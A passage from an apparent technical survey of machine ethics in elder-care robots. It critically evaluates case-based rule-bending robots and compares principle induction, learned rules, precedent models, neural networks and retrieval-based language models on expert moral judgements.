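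In the slides, Ramanayake and Nallur describe a comparison across two dilemmas in which the utilitarian robot does favour wellbeing. They report that this robot still behaved unpredictably, although its preferences were similar to the case-based robot's. This would be a fairer comparison, but the slides give no entry times or other figures for it.

### Four characters and six missed doses

In the medication simulation, Ramanayake and Nallur gave four robots the same case base but different character settings, then ran each through the six situations from the medication table.

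The slides number the robots' patterns of behaviour from 1 to 7. The table shows which pattern each robot followed, on the assumption that each number labels a different sequence of actions.

| Case | High autonomy, very low risk | High autonomy, high risk | Moderate on all three | High wellbeing, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low impact, none missed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2. Medium impact, none missed | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
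| 3. High impact, none missed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4. Low impact, two missed | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 5. Medium impact, two missed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6. High impact, two missed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A robot's character makes no difference in cases 3, 5 and 6, where the stakes are highest and the expert agrees with the rule about alerting a care worker. In each of the other cases, the four robots show three different patterns. The robots all consult the same stored opinions, so their settings must account for the differences.

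The robot with high wellbeing follows pattern 6 in case 4, where the expert would only record the missed painkillers. In case 5, this pattern obeys the rules. The robot seems to have reported the resident in case 4 because its character settings prevented it from bending the rule, even though the case base contained the opposite advice. A family watching could easily conclude that the robot had misunderstood the carer, when it had her opinion but someone had configured it not to act on it.

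The designers meant the settings to work this way, so that a care home can make a robot more protective by changing one number, without asking a carer to judge the cases again. In other simulations, Ramanayake and Nallur tried three characters on a monitoring robot and seven on a telepresence robot, which lets people visit by video. They found that different settings could produce very different behaviour, but extreme settings didn't lead to extreme behaviour. The rules and the expert opinion presumably limit what the settings can do, since a robot's character alone isn't enough to let it bend a rule.

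### What the two ethicists rated

Two ethicists then rated each of the four robots in each of the six cases, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). The 48 ratings published by Ramanayake and Nallur average about 4.1. The average is 3.5 in cases 1 and 4, where the expert would record the incident even though the rule requires an alert, and 4.4 in the other four cases.

The robots therefore scored worst in the cases that the designers added the case base to handle. Case 2 doesn't fit this division neatly, because the expert accepts that the robot should alert someone but would have it wait until step 19. But a robot with no case base would also have alerted a care worker in cases 3, 5 and 6, which supply half of the ratings. Much of the overall average of 4.1 therefore comes from easy decisions.

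Cases 1 and 4 may have scored lower because they are harder, so that any behaviour would strike somebody as questionable, and not because the case base did harm. The ethicists did not rate a robot that only follows the rules. If they had given it an average of 2 in those two cases, 3.5 would be a clear improvement, whereas an average of 4 would mean that the case base had made things worse. This comparison would have needed only four more ratings, one from each ethicist for each case.

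The ratings also don't test retrieval by itself, because the ethicists rated a finished robot whose behaviour depends on its rules, utilities, settings and case base. They took account of each robot's character, its rules and the expert opinion stored for the case. An ethicist who has just read that an experienced carer would record the incident is more likely to accept a robot that records it. She may then rate the robot highly because she respects the carer's opinion, or thinks the robot applied it properly, and not because she would have reached the same view herself.

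The ethicists' ratings did not always reflect whether a robot copied its expert. In case 5, all four robots did what the carer wanted and obeyed the rules, in agreement with the expert. The second ethicist gave only a neutral rating to the two robots with high autonomy settings, commenting that they should have favoured the resident's autonomy more, even against the expert opinion. The other two robots did the same thing, so the complaint was about whether the behaviour suited the robot's character.

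One ethicist also considered it unacceptable for a robot to keep asking the resident to take the medicine. This objection is useful in a different way, because it is about the conduct itself and gives the designers something to fix. They could limit the number of reminders, or ask the carer to judge a fourth or fifth reminder and then store her answer.

With two raters, one person's outlook counts for half of the result. The 48 ratings cover only 12 different combinations of case and behaviour, going by the pattern numbers in the slides, because robots with different characters often did the same thing. The ratings are reasonable grounds for thinking that the robot isn't wildly wrong in these six situations, but there are too few to compare one character or method with another.

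### Generalisation and trust

In their slides, Ramanayake and Nallur define generalisation as the ability to anticipate, from known cases, when bending a rule would be advantageous and appropriate. In tests, the robots generalised better when the descriptions were fairly precise and the cases more varied, but they generalised only to a limited extent from one dilemma to another. The results also varied between implementations.

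The tests compared outcomes using the average utility difference, the order of behaviours using SVRspell distance, and timing using Hamming distance, which counts the steps at which two sequences differ. If one robot waits outside for 30 steps and then goes in, and another waits for 32, their Hamming distance is 2, although they do the same things in the same order.

Using several measures is sensible because each can miss a serious mistake. Outside the bathroom, staying by the door and leaving to charge a nearly full battery have identical utilities, so a robot that confuses them has a utility difference of zero at that moment. Hamming distance would catch this mistake but can make others look small. If one robot enters the bathroom at step 23 of a 300-step run and another enters at step 43, they differ at 20 steps, less than 7% of the run, but the resident would care a great deal about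 the 10-minute difference.

None of these measures counts how often the robot gives the verdict the expert would have given. A robot could also do well on all three for reasons unrelated to the case base, since the rules alone determine most of its behaviour in ordinary situations. The slides give no test figures, so a reader can't tell whether "limited" transfer between dilemmas means slightly better than chance or slightly worse than within one dilemma.

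The study with care workers and older adults reports significantly larger gains in trust, on average, for robots that could bend rules. Again the slides give no numbers, including the number of participants. A person controlled the robot, so its behaviour didn't depend on whether the program retrieved the right cases. The result suggests that people like the idea of a robot that breaks a rule for someone's benefit and explains why, but it doesn't show that they would trust one that sometimes retrieved the wrong case and intruded on their privacy.

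### The missing test

Ramanayake and Nallur say the main problem in evaluating such robots is a lack of ground truth, meaning no agreed list of right answers to compare with the robot's. They are correct about moral rightness, but a test of how well a model predicts the expert's judgement can use the expert's answers as the right ones.

To test how well the program predicts the carer's verdicts, a designer asks her to judge new cases, keeps them out of the case base, and counts how often the program's verdicts match hers. The test should bypass the governor, so that rules and character settings can't hide mistakes in retrieval. None of the published evaluations does this.

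The six medication cases are too few for a serious test, but they show how one would work. The designer removes one case at a time and uses the other five to predict whether the expert would accept only recording the incident. The nearest-neighbour rows below use K = 3, straight-line distance with impact divided by 2, and the medication robot's voting rule.

| Method | Correct out of 6 | Correct in cases 1 and 4 |
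|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule: recording is never acceptable | 4 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours, missed doses ÷ 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours, missed doses ÷ 10 | 6 | 2 |
| One new rule: recording is acceptable only if impact is low | 6 | 2 |

With ordinary range scaling, the case-based model does no better than the rule it is supposed to correct, and it fails in exactly the two cases where the carer disagrees with that rule. Dividing missed doses by 10 fixes this, but if that number was chosen after looking at the verdicts, those verdicts are not an independent test of the model. The new rule in the last row does just as well without a case base, but it has the same problem if it was chosen that way.

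Simple baselines such as these rules are therefore essential, because a score of 85% can sound impressive even when a program that always says no would get the same. For the bathroom, useful baselines would include the existing rule, always giving the most common verdict, and a cut-off based on how unusually long the stay is. If the case base can't beat the cut-off, the designer should use the cut-off, which is easier to explain to a resident.

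Overall accuracy can also hide the most serious mistakes. Suppose a test has 100 queries about behaviours that the rules forbid, and the carer would accept 15 of them. The rules alone predict 85 verdicts correctly. The case-based model accepts 17 behaviours, 10 of them rightly and 7 wrongly, so it predicts 88 correctly. It finds two thirds of the justified exceptions but also allows seven behaviours that the carer would forbid. Whether that is an improvement depends on what those behaviours are. Seven unreported painkillers might be tolerable, but seven unwelcome visits to the bathroom probably wouldn't be.

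The difference between 85 and 88 could also be luck. The two methods disagree on 17 queries, and the case-based model is right on 10 of them. If the methods were equally good, the case-based model would be right on at least 10 of the 17 about 31% of the time. A convincing test would need more queries on which the expert and the rules might disagree. Such queries are worth collecting deliberately, as long as the designer reports their results separately from those for ordinary evenings.

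How the designer chooses the test cases also matters. A simulation produces a new query every half minute, and a stay of 16 minutes is almost the same situation as one of 16.5. If one is in the case base and the other in the test set, the program can get the answer right without generalising. It would be better to hold back whole visits, or all the cases about one resident, and to keep the different behaviours for a single situation together. Holding back an entire dilemma would measure transfer between dilemmas, which the slides describe as limited.

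The carer's consistency limits how well any program can predict her verdicts. If she judges the same cases again a month later and gives the same verdict 90% of the time, a model that agrees with her new verdicts 88% of the time is doing about as well as possible. If she repeats herself 99% of the time, her inconsistency accounts for few of that model's errors. A second carer's verdicts would show whether the program predicts this carer better than a colleague could. A colleague's verdict is roughly what a care home would get by phoning whoever was on duty.

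In a further experiment, the designer could isolate the effect of the case base by running the simulation twice, once with the retrieved opinions and once with the carer giving her opinion directly at each decision. If the robot behaves differently in the two runs, retrieval caused the difference. If it behaves the same and ethicists still object, the problem is in the carer's judgement, the rules or the character settings, and adding more cases from the same carer is unlikely to help.

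## Other ways of learning from the same expert cases

On the six medication cases, a single rule about impact did as well as the best nearest-neighbour model, but a person had to write the rule after looking at the verdicts. A program can also find such a rule itself. Like the care robot, it starts from judged cases, but it works out a general principle from them and then decides new cases using only that principle.

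### Inferring a principle from agreed cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have developed this approach furthest. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that infers principles through dialogue with ethicists. It builds on W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which bind unless a stronger duty overrides them. Ross listed several, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, but gave no procedure for deciding which takes precedence when they conflict. The program tries to infer such a procedure from cases on which ethicists agree.

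Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, apply the method to a dilemma much like the medication robot's. A resident refuses a medicine, and the robot must decide whether to notify an overseer. Each action gets a whole-number score for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The scores run from −1 to 1 for preventing harm and for respecting autonomy, and from −2 to 2 for providing benefit. A case is the difference between the two actions' scores on each duty. If notifying scores 1 on harm and −1 on autonomy, and not notifying scores the reverse, the case is (2, −2).

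A principle consists of one or more clauses, each of which sets a minimum difference for some of the duties. One action is preferable to another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. The program finds the clauses as follows:

1. It turns each agreed case into a positive example, with the preferred action first, and a negative example, with the two actions exchanged.
2. It starts with minimums so low that every example meets them.
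3. It raises the minimums until no negative example meets them.
4. If this also excludes a positive example, it adds another clause for that example and repeats the process.

Here is a small invented example with two cases and a query.

| Situation | Notifying minus not notifying (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Ethicist's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: missing the medicine would cause harm | (2, 0, −2) | Notify |
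| Case B: the medicine would only make the resident more comfortable | (0, 2, −2) | Don't notify |
| Query: missing the medicine would cause harm and cost a great benefit | (2, 4, −2) | None yet |

The positive example from case A is (2, 0, −2). The positive example from case B is (0, −2, 2), because the ethicist prefers not to notify in that case. Reversing the signs gives the negative examples, (−2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, −2).

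Harm is the only duty on which (2, 0, −2) scores higher than (0, 2, −2), so a clause that accepts the first and rejects the second has to set a minimum on harm. The lowest whole number that works is 1. This clause excludes (0, −2, 2), which needs a clause of its own. To keep both negative examples out, that clause has to require at least −1 on harm and at least −1 on autonomy. One action is therefore preferable to another if

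- it does better on harm by at least 1, or
- it does worse by no more than 1 on harm and no more than 1 on autonomy.

In the query, notifying meets the first clause and not notifying meets neither, so the principle favours notifying. A nearest-neighbour model with K = 1 gives the opposite verdict. The query's straight-line distance is 4 from case A but only 2.83 from case B, so the model copies B's verdict. That verdict is clearly wrong, because the query differs from case A only in giving the robot an extra reason to notify. Dividing each difference by its possible range would make A the nearer case, at 0.50 compared with 0.56 for B, but the extra reason would still count as a dissimilarity.

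The principle that Anderson and Anderson's program learned from ethicists' cases has a similar form. Notifying is preferable if it does better by at least 1 on harm or at least 3 on benefit. It is also preferable if it does worse by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.

### What the principle gains and loses

A robot with such a principle can explain a decision by stating the clause that settled it, then citing the cases that produced the clause. "I told the nurse because missing this tablet would harm him" is closer to what a resident's daughter wants to know than a list of similar cases.

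If two cases contradict each other, with the same numbers but opposite verdicts, the program prompts the ethicist for a feature or a finer degree that distinguishes them, whereas a nearest-neighbour program would store both.

But the clauses can be too general, because they are as general as the cases allow. The first clause in the example sets no limit on lost autonomy. If a designer added physical restraint to the robot's options, with a much lower autonomy score, the principle would still select restraint whenever it prevented enough harm, until an ethicist supplied a case that ruled it out. A nearest-neighbour model might also choose restraint, but it could at least output the query's distance from the nearest stored case, which would be large.

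The clauses can also conflict. Suppose notifying is 1 better on harm and 2 worse on autonomy. Notifying meets the first clause and not notifying meets the second, so each counts as preferable to the other and they tie. The published principle produces the same tie when the two actions provide equal benefit.

An earlier system shows that the method needs few cases when they are described coarsely. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, considered whether a healthcare worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. In one training case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the worker should accept the refusal. Four such cases produced a principle that gives an answer for all 18 possible cases, though those answers still need checking. The verdicts came from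 the project's ethicist and from the views of two other authors, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock.

That principle allows the worker to challenge a refusal only if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause harm or a serious loss of benefit. In *Moral Coppélia*, Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues use a weighted sum instead. They multiply how far an action serves each moral goal by that goal's importance, then add the results. Under a weighted sum, a big enough benefit can outweigh any given loss of autonomy. Anderson and colleagues reject fixed weights as unable to express how the duties interact.

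The principles did well in a test with five ethicists, who each answered 28 questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. But 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with it every time. Without her, agreement was 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

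Her answers are still interesting because the program matched her on all 11 questions that were new to it. This is close to the prediction test that the elder-care case base never had. But a program that was right 76% of the time would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 11 questions, and she presumably knew the principles well.

Someone also has to supply the numbers used to calculate the duty scores. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, describe a prototype in a small Nao robot. An overseer enters the most harm that missing a medicine could do, the most good that taking it could do, and the hours until each takes full effect. The program calculates how the duty scores change over time. These scores are in effect computed utilities, and if they are wrong, even a sound principle will lead to bad advice. Anderson, Anderson and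 Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, put the method into a simulated robot and a real one.

### Rules with exceptions

*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) describes a program that learns logical rules without scoring duties. In its example, a resident asks the robot to fetch insulin that belongs to another resident, Dave. The robot consults a human teacher, who points out that Dave may be diabetic. The program learns from six labelled examples, three of them unethical, that taking someone's insulin is unethical unless the robot knows that the person isn't diabetic.

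The "unless" is useful because it keeps the robot from acting when information is missing. If Dave's medical record fails to load, the robot leaves his insulin alone, whereas a distance formula needs a separate policy for missing values. But if Dave isn't diabetic, the rule allows the robot to take his insulin without asking him, because none of the six examples recorded whether the owner had agreed.

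Dyoub and colleagues give two worked examples but report no test on new cases. They say that a shortage of training cases is one of their main difficulties, which suggests that learning rules doesn't remove the need for an expert's time.

### Precedents that bind without a distance

A court can follow a past decision without measuring how similar the new case is. If a judge ruled for one claimant, and a second claimant's position is at least as strong in every relevant respect, ruling against the second would be inconsistent. Legal theorists call this the result model of precedent.

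To use it for the bathroom robot, a designer has to state which way each feature counts. More minutes of silence and more past emergencies both favour going in. If cᵢ is a stored case's value on feature i and xᵢ is the query's value, then

- an approval of going in binds the query if xᵢ ≥ cᵢ for every i, and
- a refusal binds the query if xᵢ ≤ cᵢ for every i.

In one of the five invented bathroom cases, the carer refused entry after 17 minutes for a resident with no past emergencies. This refusal also covers every shorter stay by such a resident, and it settles the 17-minute query that the neighbours' vote got wrong. Her approvals cover stays of at least 17 minutes by residents with one or more past emergencies, and of at least 26 minutes by residents with none. A 20-minute stay by a resident with no past emergencies falls between these precedents, so the robot has no verdict and should ask.

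The comparison needs no distance because it compares each feature only with itself, minutes with minutes and emergencies with emergencies, so there are no relative weights to choose. Only the order of a feature's values matters. Medicine impact could be scored 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 5, and the same precedents would bind.

The table repeats the earlier test on the six medication cases, removing one case at a time. The nearest-neighbour row comes from that test, with both features divided by 2. The threshold rule is the simplest cut-off on one feature that fits the five remaining verdicts.

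| Method | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Threshold rule, fitted again each time | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Precedents | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The threshold rule has an advantage here because these verdicts depend on only one feature. The precedents did not determine a verdict for cases 2 and 4 because no remaining case was at least as strong on both features. If the robot can phone a carer, asking about both cases is better than getting them wrong.

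With many features, however, it would have to ask about most queries. If two cases differ at random on ten finely graded, unrelated features, the chance that the first is at least as high as the second on all ten is 1 in 1,024. Fifty stored cases would then settle fewer than 5% of queries. Real features are often related, which helps, but a long list of features still leaves most queries without a precedent.

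The method also assumes that a feature always counts in the same direction, which holism about reasons denies. The designer would therefore have to treat a silent bathroom and a silent bedroom at night, for example, as separate contexts. One careless judgement can also affect many other cases. If the carer carelessly approves entry after 10 minutes, her approval also applies to every longer stay. In this case base, the program would detect the conflict with her refusal at 17 minutes and could flag it to her.

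A precedent justifies a decision better than a short distance does, because the robot can tell the daughter that a carer approved of going in when there was less reason to worry. So it would make sense to check for precedents before holding any vote, and to let the nearest cases decide, if at all, only when no precedent applies. In the query about notifying, case A is a precedent and would have overruled the nearer case B.

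### Neural networks trained on moral cases

Training a neural network adjusts its numerical weights until its outputs match the verdicts on the training cases. The trained network takes a new case as a list of features and uses the weights to reach a verdict, without needing the training cases or a stated principle. In 2006 Marcello Guarini trained such networks on cases of killing and allowing to die. According to Anderson and Anderson, his approach classifies these acts as acceptable or unacceptable depending on motives and consequences.

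The attraction is that a network can learn how features interact. A network can represent the earlier example, in which pleasure improves a harmless act but worsens a cruel one, with one intermediate unit, h:

h = max(0, cruelty + pleasure − 1)

score = pleasure − cruelty − 2h

With the same coding as before, h is 1 only when an act is both cruel and pleasant. The formula reproduces all four of the expert's scores, and no designer has to think of the combination in advance. But if the training cases include no such act, they don't determine the weight on h.

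With a few dozen expert cases, many sets of weights will fit the verdicts equally well but give different verdicts on new cases. The network also offers little explanation and is hard to correct. Pontier and colleagues report that reclassifying cases is a problem for Guarini's approach because it lacks reflection and explicit representation. If a carer objects that the robot ignored a resident's past fall, there is no clause or stored case to edit, so the designer has to add examples, retrain the network and check that its other answers haven't changed.

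### Predicting judgements from their context

Two recent studies also use explicit descriptions of cases but learn from the public instead of experts. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) collected judgements of 300 short scenarios from 101 people, whom they don't describe as experts. The scenarios covered six actions, including euthanasia, stealing and lying for one's own benefit, with 50 versions of each. Each person judged 50 scenarios, choosing blame, support or a neutral answer for each, so only about 17 people judged each scenario.

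Their system, COMETH, works in four steps:

1. A language model reduces each scenario to its main action, and the program groups scenarios whose actions have similar wording.
2. For each action, the program groups scenarios that people judged alike. These groups are the "moral contexts".
3. A language model lists yes-or-no features that distinguish the contexts, and the program learns a weight for each feature.
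4. The features of a scenario determine its most likely context, and the most common judgement in that context becomes the prediction.

The second step reverses the logic of a nearest-neighbour model by treating scenarios as similar if they received similar judgements, even if their details differ. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. Of those who judged it, 59% supported the farmer, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. The program compares these shares with the average for each existing context, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of proportions describes another. The divergence from the closest context is about 0.06, which is below the limit of 0.12, so the program adds the scenario to that context.

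COMETH's predictions matched the majority judgement about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models asked directly. Random guessing among three answers would score 33%, so the improvement is real but less impressive than it sounds. The comparison used three open language models with 7 to 80 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for the strongest current ones. Scores also depended heavily on the phrasing of the question, and one model's ranged from 41% to 64%.

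The weights show which facts influenced a prediction, such as explicit consent in a euthanasia scenario. This is more informative than a list of neighbours, but it explains what separates groups of judgements rather than each person's reasons, which may differ even between two people who support the farmer. Morlat and colleagues also acknowledge that the system needs survey data, works best when scenarios have a consistent sentence structure, and cannot abstain.

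In a 2025 summary of their study of cutting in line, Awad and colleagues report how well their model predicts individual answers. The model first fixes the scenario, then estimates evaluations such as the benefit to the person cutting in, and then predicts whether someone would allow cutting in. The simplest version, SEP-Table, divides the evaluations into quarters and returns the most frequent answer in the training data. It is close to a lookup table, like the case sets in Chen and colleagues' pill-sorting robot.

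Awad and colleagues compared two versions of their model with standard methods. They trained on four fifths of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated this five times. The F1 score combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 78.7% | 0.733 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 78.7% | 0.731 |
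| SEP-SVM | 78.3% | 0.722 |
| Random forest | 76.5% | 0.712 |
| Vorace (an ensemble of neural networks) | 71.7% | 0.662 |
| Support vector machine | 71.2% | 0.649 |

They say their model outperforms standard methods, but it only ties with XGBoost on accuracy, and the difference in F1 is far smaller than the variation between test rounds. Its clearer advantages are that it trains in about a fifth of the time and that a person can read the table.

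The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and there were only 25 stories. If answers about the same story appeared in both the training and test data, the scores mainly measure how well the model predicts another person's view of a situation it was trained on. A care robot has to predict one expert's view of new situations.

### Retrieving judged cases by their text

A language model can also work directly with written cases, which removes most of the hand-coding. Two 2023 proposals, *Case Repositories* and *Case Law Grounding*, take this approach. *Case Repositories* suggests collecting questions people might ask an AI system, having experts in the field identify the dimensions that matter, and asking the public to judge variations. In *Case Law Grounding*, a person or a language model consults past judgements of similar cases before deciding a new one.

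In a typical retrieval system, a program called an encoder turns each stored description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The system does the same with the query, finds the closest stored texts and gives them, along with their verdicts, to a language model, which writes an answer. A carer could describe a case in her own words, including the promise or the frightening relative that the feature vector left out.

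The designer no longer has to choose the features, but loses control over what counts as similar. An encoder will probably place "She told the robot to stay out of the bathroom two minutes ago" close to the same sentence with "forty" instead of "two", although the carer would give opposite verdicts. A report about a resident who hasn't stirred in her armchair for forty minutes may be more relevant to the forty-minute bathroom case than the two-minute one is, but it has fewer words in common with it and a different topic. General-purpose encoders learn from how people use language, so there is little reason to expect their distances to follow moral importance.

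COMETH avoids part of this problem by using text similarity only to recognise the action, and human judgements to separate the contexts. It grouped the actions well, scoring up to 0.90 on an index where 1 means perfect grouping, but the score depended on how the language model summarised each scenario. When Morlat and colleagues asked one model for a single word, it summarised a doctor performing euthanasia on a terminally ill adult as "Administer", which could also describe giving a flu jab.

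The designer of a care robot could similarly have a language model extract the minutes, the past emergencies and any promises from each description, let the carer correct them, and then check for precedents. Text similarity would still help find old cases that involve a consideration missing from the list.

A language model may ignore the retrieved cases and rely on what it learned in training, whereas a vote is determined by the cases. The model's explanation may then cite the carer's cases even though they didn't affect its answer. The designer can test for this by reversing the verdicts on the retrieved cases and asking again. If the answer almost never changes, the robot isn't following the carer's judgement.
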